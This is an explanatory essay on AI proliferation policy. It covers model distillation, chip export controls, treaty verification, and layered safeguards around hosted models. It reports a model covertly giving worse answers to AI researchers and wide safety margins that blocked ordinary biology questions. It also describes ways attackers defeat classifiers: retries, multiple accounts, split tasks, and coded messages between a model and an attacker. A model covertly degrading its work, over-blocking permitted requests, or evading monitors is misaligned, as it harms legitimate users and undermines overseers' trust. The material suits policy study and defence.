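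A laboratory can tell fewer people about each method, though this slows research because a colleague who could have spotted a mistake may never see the work. It can also screen staff more strictly, but by one count nearly half of top AI researchers come originally from China. According to AI Frontiers, a secret government project would probably be unable to complete background checks on many of the people it would want. Dean Ball, a policy researcher quoted there, expects top engineers to join a start-up if the government tells them to live somewhere remote.

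Secrecy has not kept the group of leading developers small. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* noted that companies had more and more trade secrets, yet the number of developers at or near the frontier was growing. Those that caught up may have hired competitors' staff, made the same discoveries themselves or trained their models on answers from competitors' models.

### How distillation works

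Distillation needs no insider. A developer writes questions that cover a skill it wants, such as finding mistakes in code, and sends them to a stronger "teacher" model. It throws out poor answers, often by running tests or asking another model to judge them. It then trains its own "student" model to reproduce the good ones, one token at a time. For each token in the teacher's answer, the training program calculates:

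loss = −ln(probability the student gave to that token)

If the student gave the teacher's token a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. Training changes the student's weights to make that token more likely, and at a probability of 0.8 the loss is about 0.22. After training on thousands of the teacher's answers, the student tends to write what the teacher would have written, even for new but similar questions.

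The most useful answers include the teacher's reasoning. A student trained only on final answers has to work out the steps itself, but a full transcript gives it each step to imitate. The teacher can also write practice tasks or grade the student's attempts for reinforcement learning.

In distillation, the student model has its own weights and learns only to behave like the teacher on the kinds of questions the student's developer asked. AI Frontiers' description of distillation as partly reconstructing the teacher's weights is therefore misleading. A small student may not be able to learn everything the teacher can do, and its developer still needs a good base model and chips to train it.

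The developer also learns very little about how the teacher model was made. A company could collect a million answers from o1 without learning which training settings OpenAI had used. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who had themselves trained a model on o1's answers, warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

The teacher's safeguards may not carry over either. A student learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its training includes refusals, and a developer who wants hacking skill has little reason to collect them.

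### How much copying is there?

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic did not sell access to Claude in China. Anthropic says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, which came during MiniMax's campaign. The same month, Google reported that someone had sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts to draw out its reasoning.

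The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much ability a company copied. DeepSeek's share looks small, but the s1 team greatly improved a model's mathematics with 1,000 examples. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused, and it relied on its own records, with support from industry partners in some cases.

In April the White House made the same accusation in a memo by Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office. He wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, according to The Telegraph India. He promised to share information with American companies and consider ways to hold the foreign entities accountable. Semafor reports that the companies had already started sharing information about such attempts with one another.

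Reuters later looked for evidence on the Chinese side, reviewing more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Its November report, which The Straits Times carried as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, concluded that distillation had spread from universities into ordinary industrial use. Companies had built software to automate it and employed specialists to prepare the training material.

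The papers describe fairly modest projects. The Shanghai Jiao Tong team selected about 5,000 answers from o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on them. Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to improve smaller Qwen models in languages other than Chinese. In February 2026, Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to teach a smaller model how to divide programming work among several AI agents.

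These documents are good evidence that distillation from American models is common in China, partly because the researchers described it themselves. They are weaker evidence of the covert campaigns described in the White House memo, since a company running thousands of fraudulent accounts is unlikely to publish a paper about them. In its own documents, the Chinese government encourages distillation as a way to bring cheaper AI into factories, but does not tell companies to distil American models.

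American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment. Anthropic also calls distillation legitimate and says leading laboratories use it on their own models, so the disagreement is about distilling another company's model without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit customers from using their models' answers to build competing models, but breaking a company's terms is not automatically theft.

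On 23 July Treasury Secretary Bessent wrote that sanctions would be "on the table" when distillation crossed that line. He also threatened to put companies on the Entity List, which would require them to have a licence to buy many American products. These measures could hurt a Chinese company that needs foreign chips or customers, but they would not remove what its model had already learned. Chinese developers have since asked their own regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins, according to a person familiar with the discussions.

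A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several, including better engineering and algorithms. The second view fits the evidence better. DeepSeek invented GRPO, and R1-Zero improved greatly through trial and error, without solutions from a teacher model. Distillation could still explain much of the progress in a particular skill, such as hacking, where a company has fewer examples of its own.

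### What it costs to slow the copiers

Anthropic's first defences were detectors for suspicious patterns across many accounts, stricter identity checks for some types of customer, and information sharing with other companies. In October, Anthropic claimed in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that newer methods had cut the data copiers harvested by 90 to 99%. These methods mostly protect the transcripts of Claude's reasoning. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes limits on moving reasoning data between accounts, a two-stage filter that blocks attempts to extract it, and bans or usage caps for persistent abusers. The company has banned tens of thousands of accounts.

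Even if a campaign the size of MiniMax's were cut by 99%, it would still produce about 130,000 exchanges. That is probably too few to copy a broad range of skills, but the s1 result suggests it could be plenty for a narrow one.

The figures also come from Anthropic's own evaluation, and the company doesn't know how long the defences will last, as Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* points out. One check would be to watch the lag between open and closed models. If distillation is the main reason Chinese companies keep up, and the defences work, the lag should grow in 2027 unless the companies switch to copying a competitor's model.

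Anthropic said Z.ai had tried to distil Claude while developing GLM-5.3, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Z.ai credits GLM-5.3's gains to more reinforcement learning. Both accounts could be true, because a developer can use another company's model to write the tasks or grade the answers for reinforcement learning.

These protections also affect honest customers. Anthropic says its filter wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests, which could still be up to 1,000 in every million. Since 24 September it has charged for some blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive, but legitimate users can be charged too. Some developers had to change their software to fit the new limits. Anthropic says it has also turned away significant revenue.

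In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 with hidden limits on work towards building advanced language models. Users who asked for help with such work could get worse answers without warning. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* says the limits affected training rival models and debugging AI code, and did not appear in the model's documentation. Clubic's *Anthropic s'excuse* (2026) calls them a filter against distillation and says the model's technical report did disclose them. The limits seem to have covered more than copying, since a researcher can debug training code without using Claude's answers as training data.

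A company may hide a limit so that copiers train on bad answers without knowing it. But honest researchers also pay for those answers and may build on them. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports that after an outcry, Anthropic said, "We made the wrong tradeoff". It kept the restriction but promised to tell users whenever it refused a request or passed it to a weaker model. Infobae's *“Claude no sabotea el trabajo”, asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that in November an Anthropic manager repeated that hiding the limits had been wrong and said the company had withdrawn them on 10 June. Users were still complaining that Claude sabotaged long machine-learning projects. The manager denied this and blamed excessive caution, but Anthropic will find it harder to convince people that there are no other hidden limits because it has already hidden one.

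### When AI can find the secret itself

In a talk published on 13 November, Joshua Achiam argued that secrecy will protect companies less than it used to. He was OpenAI's chief futurist until July 2026, according to Forbes BiH's *Bivši futurista OpenAI-ja upozorava na AI sisteme*. Head Topics' *AI時代は「技術を隠す」戦略が通用しない？* explains that a rival doesn't need to steal a hidden technology if AI can help it reach the same result independently. The article adds that AI has already reached some unpublished scientific findings unaided.

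Mathematics offers some evidence for this. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 400 problems in October, and the computer scientist Thore Husfeldt said that AI results announced every week or two "just annihilate the ongoing research projects of many people". TechRadar's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't slow science paper blitz* quotes him, but notes that nobody outside OpenAI had verified one of the most dramatic results. The researchers had not been hiding their projects, and the models could have learned from their earlier papers. Still, starting first gave them much less of a lead than before. OpenAI's and Anthropic's separate discoveries in cryptography may be another example.

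Faster research can make a method harder to keep secret, because rivals are more likely to discover it themselves. Suppose five rivals each have a 10% chance of discovering a secret method in a given year. The chance that none finds it is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If AI raises each rival's chance to 40%, the chance that none finds it falls to 8%. These percentages are invented, and real rivals' chances are not independent, because they read the same papers and may use similar models. But a secret that several groups are looking for can be short-lived even if each group is more likely to fail than succeed in a given year.

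Training methods should be harder to rediscover this way than mathematical proofs. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation, but a developer has to train a model to learn whether a new method works. AI can suggest better experiments and write the code for them, but someone still has to pay for the chips. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects AI to start automating AI research within the next year or two, as it has already started to automate mathematics. If he is right, companies with plenty of chips would rediscover one another's methods first, while small groups would have to wait for cheaper models and computing.

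Companies could also lose legal protection, because US law does not treat information as a trade secret if others can readily work it out. John Marsh, a trade secrets lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* (2026), expects AI to make more information too easy to obtain for it to count as a trade secret.

Achiam's argument is strongest for ideas that a rival can reach by reasoning and computing, and much weaker for model weights. An AI system may rediscover a training method, but a company would still have to pay for a full training run to get a comparable model, unless it stole the weights.

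### Where security spending helps

Protecting weights is therefore the best use of a laboratory's security budget. Few people need direct access to them, and the files are so large that a laboratory can slow attempts to copy them and watch for those attempts. Reaching SL3 would protect the weights from most criminals. Protecting them from a determined state would cost far more, and may not be possible for a model that thousands of customers use over the internet.

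Spending on defenses can also make distillation slower and more expensive, but a company can't prevent it entirely while selling useful answers. The benefit of that spending depends on what competitors do. If Anthropic blocks a copier and another laboratory does not, the copier can train on that laboratory's model instead and perhaps lose only the skills at which Claude is better.

Know-how is the hardest thing for a laboratory to protect by spending money. Good security can catch someone who copies thousands of pages, as Ding did, but it cannot stop an engineer from remembering why an experiment failed. A laboratory can pay people to stay and limit how many of them know each method. That may delay a leak by months, which is long enough to protect some secrets but not a general training method.

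## Can national controls hold while other countries compete?

A laboratory that never leaks still can't stop a competitor abroad from building a similar model and publishing the weights. Once that happens, the first laboratory's secrecy no longer protects anyone, even in its own country. Barnett thinks authorities might still be able to act if only a small group had received the weights, though they would struggle to confirm that nobody had copied them again. After thousands of downloads, it would be too late. A restriction can therefore fail even if it covers nine out of ten capable developers.

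### Why companies publish their weights

On Epoch AI's index, the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai (also called Zhipu), but Mistral in France has also published weights, as has OpenAI for gpt-oss-120B.

A company that is behind its competitors has good commercial reasons to give its model away. Few customers will pay for the second-best hosted model, but many will try a free one, and some will later buy support or hosting from the company. Publishing the model also lets others supply the computers, which helps a company short of chips. Foreign customers who don't want to send their data to China can run the model themselves. The American shutdown of Fable 5 in June gave them another reason to do so, since no government can shut off a model they have already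 downloaded.

States can benefit as well. The Chinese government wants cheap AI in its factories, and free models help with that. If engineers in other countries build their products on Chinese models, China also gains some influence over the technology they use.

Chinese companies' releases show little sign of restraint. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 although the model could build complete exploits without human help, and the Chinese authorities did not prevent the release. Alibaba offered its large Qwen3-Max model only as a hosted service in 2025, but this is weak evidence of concern about misuse, because a company may keep weights private to sell access.

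### What chip controls can limit

Export controls on chips are the strongest material tool the United States has against a foreign competitor. The Commerce Department requires a licence to export chips above a set performance level to China and certain other countries. The United States and some of its allies also restrict sales of the machines that make advanced chips, so that China can't easily replace the restricted chips with its own. These controls are feasible because a handful of companies supply the most advanced chips, the fast memory they use and the lithography machines that print their circuits.

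The controls mainly limit large training runs, which need thousands of chips working together. They also limit how many copies of a finished model a company can run, and so how many customers it can serve or how many experiments its AI agents can do at once.

National controls do very little to stop someone from running one copy of an open model. The weights of a top open model take up about a terabyte. Nvidia's H100, the chip that policy papers often use as a unit, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 can hold the model with some room to spare. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, and a group that can't afford to buy them can rent them by the hour.

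### The rule of 16 November 2026

Chinese companies were using American chips without importing them, by training models in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule against this, which took effect three days later.

Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre now needs a US licence if they know the data centre will give a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing. The rule treats companies from Russia, Iran, North Korea and some other countries the same way. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also applies to chips already installed abroad. If a Malaysian data centre starts renting too much computing to a Chinese company, its operator needs permission from the US government.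 Sellers must keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the limit equals about 750 H100s. Data centres already above it have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Exporters also need a licence to send the most advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The rule also formally repeals the AI diffusion rule, including its control on model weights, which the department had never enforced.

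By a rough calculation, a company with 750 H100 chips could repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1 in about five months. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at a precision commonly used for training, and a well-run cluster might achieve 40% of that, so 750 chips would perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the diffusion rule would have begun to control weights, would take the same chips more than ten years.

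The limit is therefore low enough to obstruct a new frontier model but not a model like R1. It also counts separate data centres together only if they share computing resources or workloads, so a company might be able to rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. Those chips would be of little use for one large training run, which requires constant data exchange between chips, but they would be enough to run many copies of a finished model. Barnett warns that researchers are getting better at training across distant clusters, which would make smaller sites more useful for training too.

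### Have the controls slowed China down?

The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since October 2022, yet Chinese models were still only months behind American ones in 2026. DeepSeek trained R1 on the H800, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with the early rules. Z.ai attributes GLM-5.3's improvement to more reinforcement learning on an existing base model, so the company may not have needed a large new cluster.

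But nobody knows how far behind those companies would have been with unlimited chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Companies also rent computers abroad, which shows they can't get enough at home. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the November rule, which suggests it expects the rule to hurt.

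Weak enforcement makes it hard to judge export controls by their past record. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) describes suspicions that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats have asked for records to find out whether officials mishandled the investigation. If many chips got through, the small gap between American and Chinese models is weaker evidence of what well-enforced controls could do.

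The controls have probably slowed Chinese companies, but not by enough to contain a capability for years. It will be hard to tell how much the November rule adds, because if the gap widens in 2027, Anthropic's new defences against distillation could also be the reason.

American policy may change again before then. In an interview with Fox News, Trump suggested letting China buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. The delay might preserve an American lead at the frontier, but a Chinese company could still use those chips to reproduce the dangerous abilities of today's models.

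### Barnett's closing window

Chip controls have to be in place before anyone trains the model that governments want to prevent. Barnett starts from this premise in *The Closing Window* and identifies 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they all wanted to. He also judges how hard each would be to undo.

| How hard to undo | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient algorithms; new ways of building AI that need much less training; a catastrophically dangerous model being trained, released or able to spread by itself |
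| Difficult | Losing track of existing or new chips; training across scattered clusters; failed limits on research; society coming to depend on AI; geopolitical changes such as a US–China war |
| Reversible | Ways to fool chip monitoring; political influence of AI companies; states refusing inspection; weak enforcement |

Some of these problems make others worse. If governments lose track of many chips, for example, each gain in efficiency lets the owners of those chips train a more dangerous model in secret. Once such a model exists, inspectors have to watch everyone who could run it, and running it may take only a few chips.

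Barnett wants governments to track chips now and require new ones to report their location. He also wants governments to rent computing to small buyers instead of selling them hardware, which keeps the chips in large data centres that inspectors can find. The November rule partly works against this aim, because a Chinese company that can't rent computing abroad has more reason to buy or smuggle chips.

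The main difficulty with Barnett's argument is that nobody can say when it will be too late to act. He admits this and concludes that governments should act early. But the same reasoning would support acting at almost any time, and governments can't use it to judge how much to give up to keep the option open. This makes his less burdensome proposals, such as reporting chip stocks, easier to defend than a halt.

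### A treaty that limits research

MIRI, the non-profit where Barnett works, has drafted a treaty for such a halt. The treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every mental task, until developers can build it safely. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the draft, think this might take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement and press other countries to join.

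The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what R1 took. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. By the same rough calculation as before, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10²² operations and five years to reach 10²⁴.

These limits would weaken over time if research continued. Scher and colleagues assume that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, a permitted run of 10²⁴ operations would match a model that takes 27 times as much computing to train today. A single invention can also speed this up. They credit the transformer alone with about two years' worth of progress. The treaty would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, and work that would make cheating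 easier, such as methods for training across scattered computers. It would still allow specialised projects such as self-driving cars.

Scher and colleagues concede that neither Washington nor Beijing is worried enough to sign the treaty. They suggest starting with exchanges of information and adding restrictions as concern grows. Many arms-control agreements developed this way, but the process takes time, and Scher and colleagues think delay would make the treaty harder to enforce. A government that doubts the danger of superintelligence would also see major drawbacks, including restrictions on scientists, intrusive inspections and, for the United States, the loss of its lead.

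The treaty lets everyone keep using existing AI, including models they have already downloaded, so a criminal could still use GLM-5.3 to attack a hospital. It could prevent a stronger successor, but only if governments could tell whether others were obeying it.

### Could inspectors verify a halt on research?

Inspectors would have to know where the chips are and whether their owners are training new models or running existing ones. Chips in large data centres are relatively easy to find, because the buildings use a lot of power and the supply chain leaves records. It is harder to tell what the chips are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes one design that would let chips compute only after an approved program had checked the model's inputs and outputs and signed its approval, and rates it as one to four years from being feasible.

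Research is harder to observe because it can start with little computing capacity. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a study of the innovations behind two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of those innovations needed less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide, and no known method could find every cluster of that size in the world.

Inspectors have a better chance of detecting secret research when it requires large training runs. Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so researchers eventually need a big cluster to test them. If inspectors reviewed the code for every large training run, they could look for methods unknown before the ban. A secret group could still develop a new method on eight chips, but it would risk exposure when it tried to use that method on a monitored cluster.

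Inspectors could also question researchers and pay people who report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already gives informants 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid them more than $2 billion. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, so a government would have trouble moving many of them into a secret project unnoticed. The treaty banning chemical weapons lets members demand an inspection of any site at short notice, but no country has used that right, so it is hard to know whether a great power would accept such an inspection.

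*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* leaves open how easy verification would be. The evidence suggests that inspectors could catch many violations by companies that cooperate with monitoring, but far fewer by a state using a hidden data centre. Better AI would make hidden state research a bigger problem, because a state could run AI researchers on hidden chips instead of recruiting people who might talk. It could also run as many copies of those AI researchers as its chips could support.

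### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on deterrence to restrain China, an idea they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country seemed close to AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals could disrupt the project, first through spying and cyberattacks on the training run and, in the extreme case, by bombing the data centre.

Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project can deter it only if a government can see that the rival is getting close and know which step would provoke an attack. Nuclear deterrence relies mostly on the threat of retaliation for an attack that everyone can see. Sabotage would have to come before the dangerous model was finished, based on intelligence that might be wrong. A state could mistake an ordinary data centre for a bid for dominance, or miss a breakthrough that needed few extra chips. Bombing a nuclear power's data centre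 could also start the kind of war that deterrence is supposed to prevent.

Barnett lists military force as one way to enforce an agreement, but recognises that leaders might be unwilling to use it. Smaller acts of sabotage are a more believable threat, though they would probably delay a rival with backups by only months. Once a developer has published a model's weights, sabotage cannot reverse the release.

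### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Talks between the US and Chinese governments have produced an agreement to improve communication about AI risks, which is much less than a treaty. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* attributes the agreement to the presidents' earlier meetings in 2026, in Beijing and Washington. The presidents met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen.

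According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep it always under human control. The Chinese state agency's account mentions no agreement on AI, but BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to set up minimum guardrails. It also reports that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. The White House had not released its own account when HeadTopics reported on the meeting, so it is best to treat the agreement as unconfirmed.

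Trump also said at the summit that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His position does not rule out an agreement between the two countries, but it makes the wider treaty that MIRI wants less likely. Better communication could still help if one country's AI system attacked computers in the other and officials needed to explain that it was an accident. It would not stop a company in either country from publishing weights.

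### Common limits for companies

Companies could try to agree on limits of their own. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers commit to stopping at a common limit until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes basing the limit partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token. The logarithm of perplexity is the average, over many tokens, of the same −ln(probability) loss that developers use in distillation, so a lower score means better prediction.

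Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives OpenAI's results on a fixed sample of its own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which means it typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%. GPT-4 scored 0.91, or 40%. At about 0.76, or 47%, OpenAI's models began to solve long-unsolved mathematics problems. Pachocki expects further major abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, or about 50%, but he doesn't know what they will be. He did not say where the first limit should be.

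Laboratories usually keep such figures secret, and Pachocki accepts that publishing them shows competitors where OpenAI stands. Rivals can learn from them that better prediction has continued to bring new abilities, which might encourage them to spend more. But they can't learn how OpenAI achieved this, and they can't test their own models on OpenAI's private code. The disclosure therefore reveals fairly little, and other companies could hardly discuss a common measure without some figures.

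The measure needs work before companies can use it as a limit. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well and each has a total loss of 900. The model that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens scores 0.90, while the one that splits it into 1,200 scores 0.75 and seems much closer to the limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would largely fix this.

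Cheating on a limit on pre-training perplexity is harder to prevent. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Developers can also improve a model a great deal after its main training without changing its pre-training perplexity, as DeepSeek did when it turned its base model into R1.

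Larsen and colleagues also worry that while companies waited at the limit, their researchers would keep finding better methods that they were not yet allowed to use in full, and that a competitor could steal these methods. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit this research as well, which again raises the problem of verification. They still think Pachocki's proposal would be worth adopting if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because companies could improve the standard later.

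Sam Altman supports the idea and has linked it to the accord that six American companies signed in September, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. But Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that the essay announced no agreement between companies. No Chinese developer signed the September accord. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that company could then publish its model's weights.

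## What can safeguards around a deployed model do?

AI companies have not agreed on a common limit, so each decides what its strongest models will do for customers. Anthropic and OpenAI both check requests and answers in several layers because they expect any single layer to fail sometimes.

### One request through a hosted service

Suppose a customer asks a hosted model to write a program that exploits a flaw in a hospital's booking software. The company can first consider what it knows about the account, such as whether the customer has proved their identity and what they have asked for before. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses a wider range of hacking requests from accounts that look risky than from other accounts.

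A classifier, a smaller AI model that the company has trained to recognise dangerous requests, then checks the request. If it flags a request to Anthropic's Fable 5, the service notifies the customer and sends the request to a weaker model instead.

If the classifier misses the request, the main model may still refuse, because its developer trained it to turn down such work. A jailbreak has to overcome both the classifier and this training. On OpenAI's own set of hacking jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

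A classifier can also check the model's answer, which helps if the request hid its purpose behind innocent wording. OpenAI has added classifiers that examine the numbers inside the model while it works. But AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that when a weaker model does the checking, an attacker and a more capable model may communicate in a language or code that the weaker model does not understand.

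The last layer is a review of an account's past activity. An attacker can split an operation into harmless-looking tasks and spread them over several sessions and accounts, so a company that deletes each exchange immediately can't see the pattern. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives this as the reason the company began keeping data for 30 days when it released Fable 5.

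Many customers in regulated industries found this hard to accept, so Anthropic is building a system that lets customers store the records themselves and receive the automated warnings, without any Anthropic employee reading them. This should help a bank notice a thief using a stolen login, but it would help much less if the customer were the attacker. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable without data retention, so Anthropic can't connect their requests over time.

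### The safety margin

Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 sort hacking-related requests into four categories. Anthropic lists many examples of each, some of which appear in this table.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, stealing data, sabotaging water or power systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models miss | Block until Anthropic can better check who is asking |
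| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, investigating an attack | Allow, apart from mistakes |

A classifier can't separate these categories perfectly. Anthropic therefore sets it to block any request that doesn't look very clearly safe, including some that are probably harmless. The company calls this a safety margin. A wider margin catches more disguised attacks but also blocks more legitimate work. Anthropic made Fable's margin much wider than any earlier model's.

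The margin was widest in biology. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because its tests suggested that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Even people asking about their own blood tests were sent to a weaker model. In August Anthropic retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so biologists can't use Fable for professional research or drug development.

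Fortune (2026) reported at the launch that, in early data across all subjects, at least 95% of Fable sessions never switched to the weaker model. This figure predates the stricter classifier that Anthropic added in response to the June export directive.

### Why accounts need watching as well as requests

Even a very accurate classifier blocks many more harmless requests than malicious ones, because malicious requests are rare. In an invented example, customers send 10 million requests in a day, of which 100 are malicious. The classifier blocks 99% of the malicious requests and 0.5% of the harmless ones. It therefore stops 99 malicious requests and lets 1 through, but it also blocks about 50,000 harmless ones.

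Only about one blocked request in 500 is malicious, so a single block is weak evidence of the sender's intent. Staff also could not easily read every blocked request, because at two minutes each, one day's worth would take about 200 people eight hours.

The single request that got through also makes the classifier look safer than it is, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is:

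1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Real attempts aren't independent. Repeating a failed request may achieve nothing, but an attacker who learns from each refusal can improve their odds.

Now suppose the company closes an account after five blocked requests. The attacker's chance of success falls to about 5%. An ordinary customer who sends 100 harmless requests has less than one chance in 5,000 of losing the account by mistake, if false flags are random. But an attacker who can open 20 accounts gets 100 attempts and has a 63% chance of success again. Identity checks make the other 19 accounts harder to open. The roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic says Chinese companies used for distillation suggest that ordinary sign-up checks are not enough.

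Safeguards are also more likely to wrongly flag people whose legitimate work resembles an attack. A security engineer who tests a bank's defences for a living could easily trigger five blocks in a morning.

### Trusted access

A request to break into a bank's network can be legitimate if the bank hired the person asking, but the classifier can't detect this from the wording. Trusted access addresses this by checking customers and relaxing the safeguards for those who pass. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had complained about refusals from the leading models.

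OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers above ordinary use. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code and investigating attacks. Daybreak Red also covers authorised break-in tests and writing exploits, and only approved organisations can apply for it.

To get Blue, an individual has to prove their identity and sign in with a physical security key, so a stolen password alone won't open the account. OpenAI leaves the relaxed safeguards off until the customer turns them on. It forbids customers to resell access or use it in products for outsiders, and allows them to test only systems they own or have permission to test. OpenAI can check who a customer is much more easily than whether a system's owner, such as a hospital, agreed to a test, so it relies partly on legal promises and monitoring.

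The access tier makes a large difference to what a model will do. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how often models completed requests for advanced hacking work, such as getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its usual safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for Red customers, completed 95.0%.

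Blue switches off the classifiers around Sol, so the 2.0% result shows how much the model's own training blocks. Without the classifiers, Sol refused 98% of these requests but only 59% in the jailbreak tests. The two sets of requests differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that trained refusal works much better against people who ask plainly than against people who try to get around it.

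OpenAI restricted Astra further because it considers the model able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. When it announced the safeguards on 1 September, it limited advanced hacking work to a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but that OpenAI would not name the companies. OpenAI said access through Blue would follow. Its help pages still list relaxed safeguards on Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra only for Red customers, so an independent researcher with Blue access gets the same restricted Astra as everyone else.

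Limiting a dangerous model to a short list of users is a reasonable way to start, because a small group is easier to monitor. But it favours large organisations over the people who maintain widely used free software, who often work alone.

### How serious is a jailbreak?

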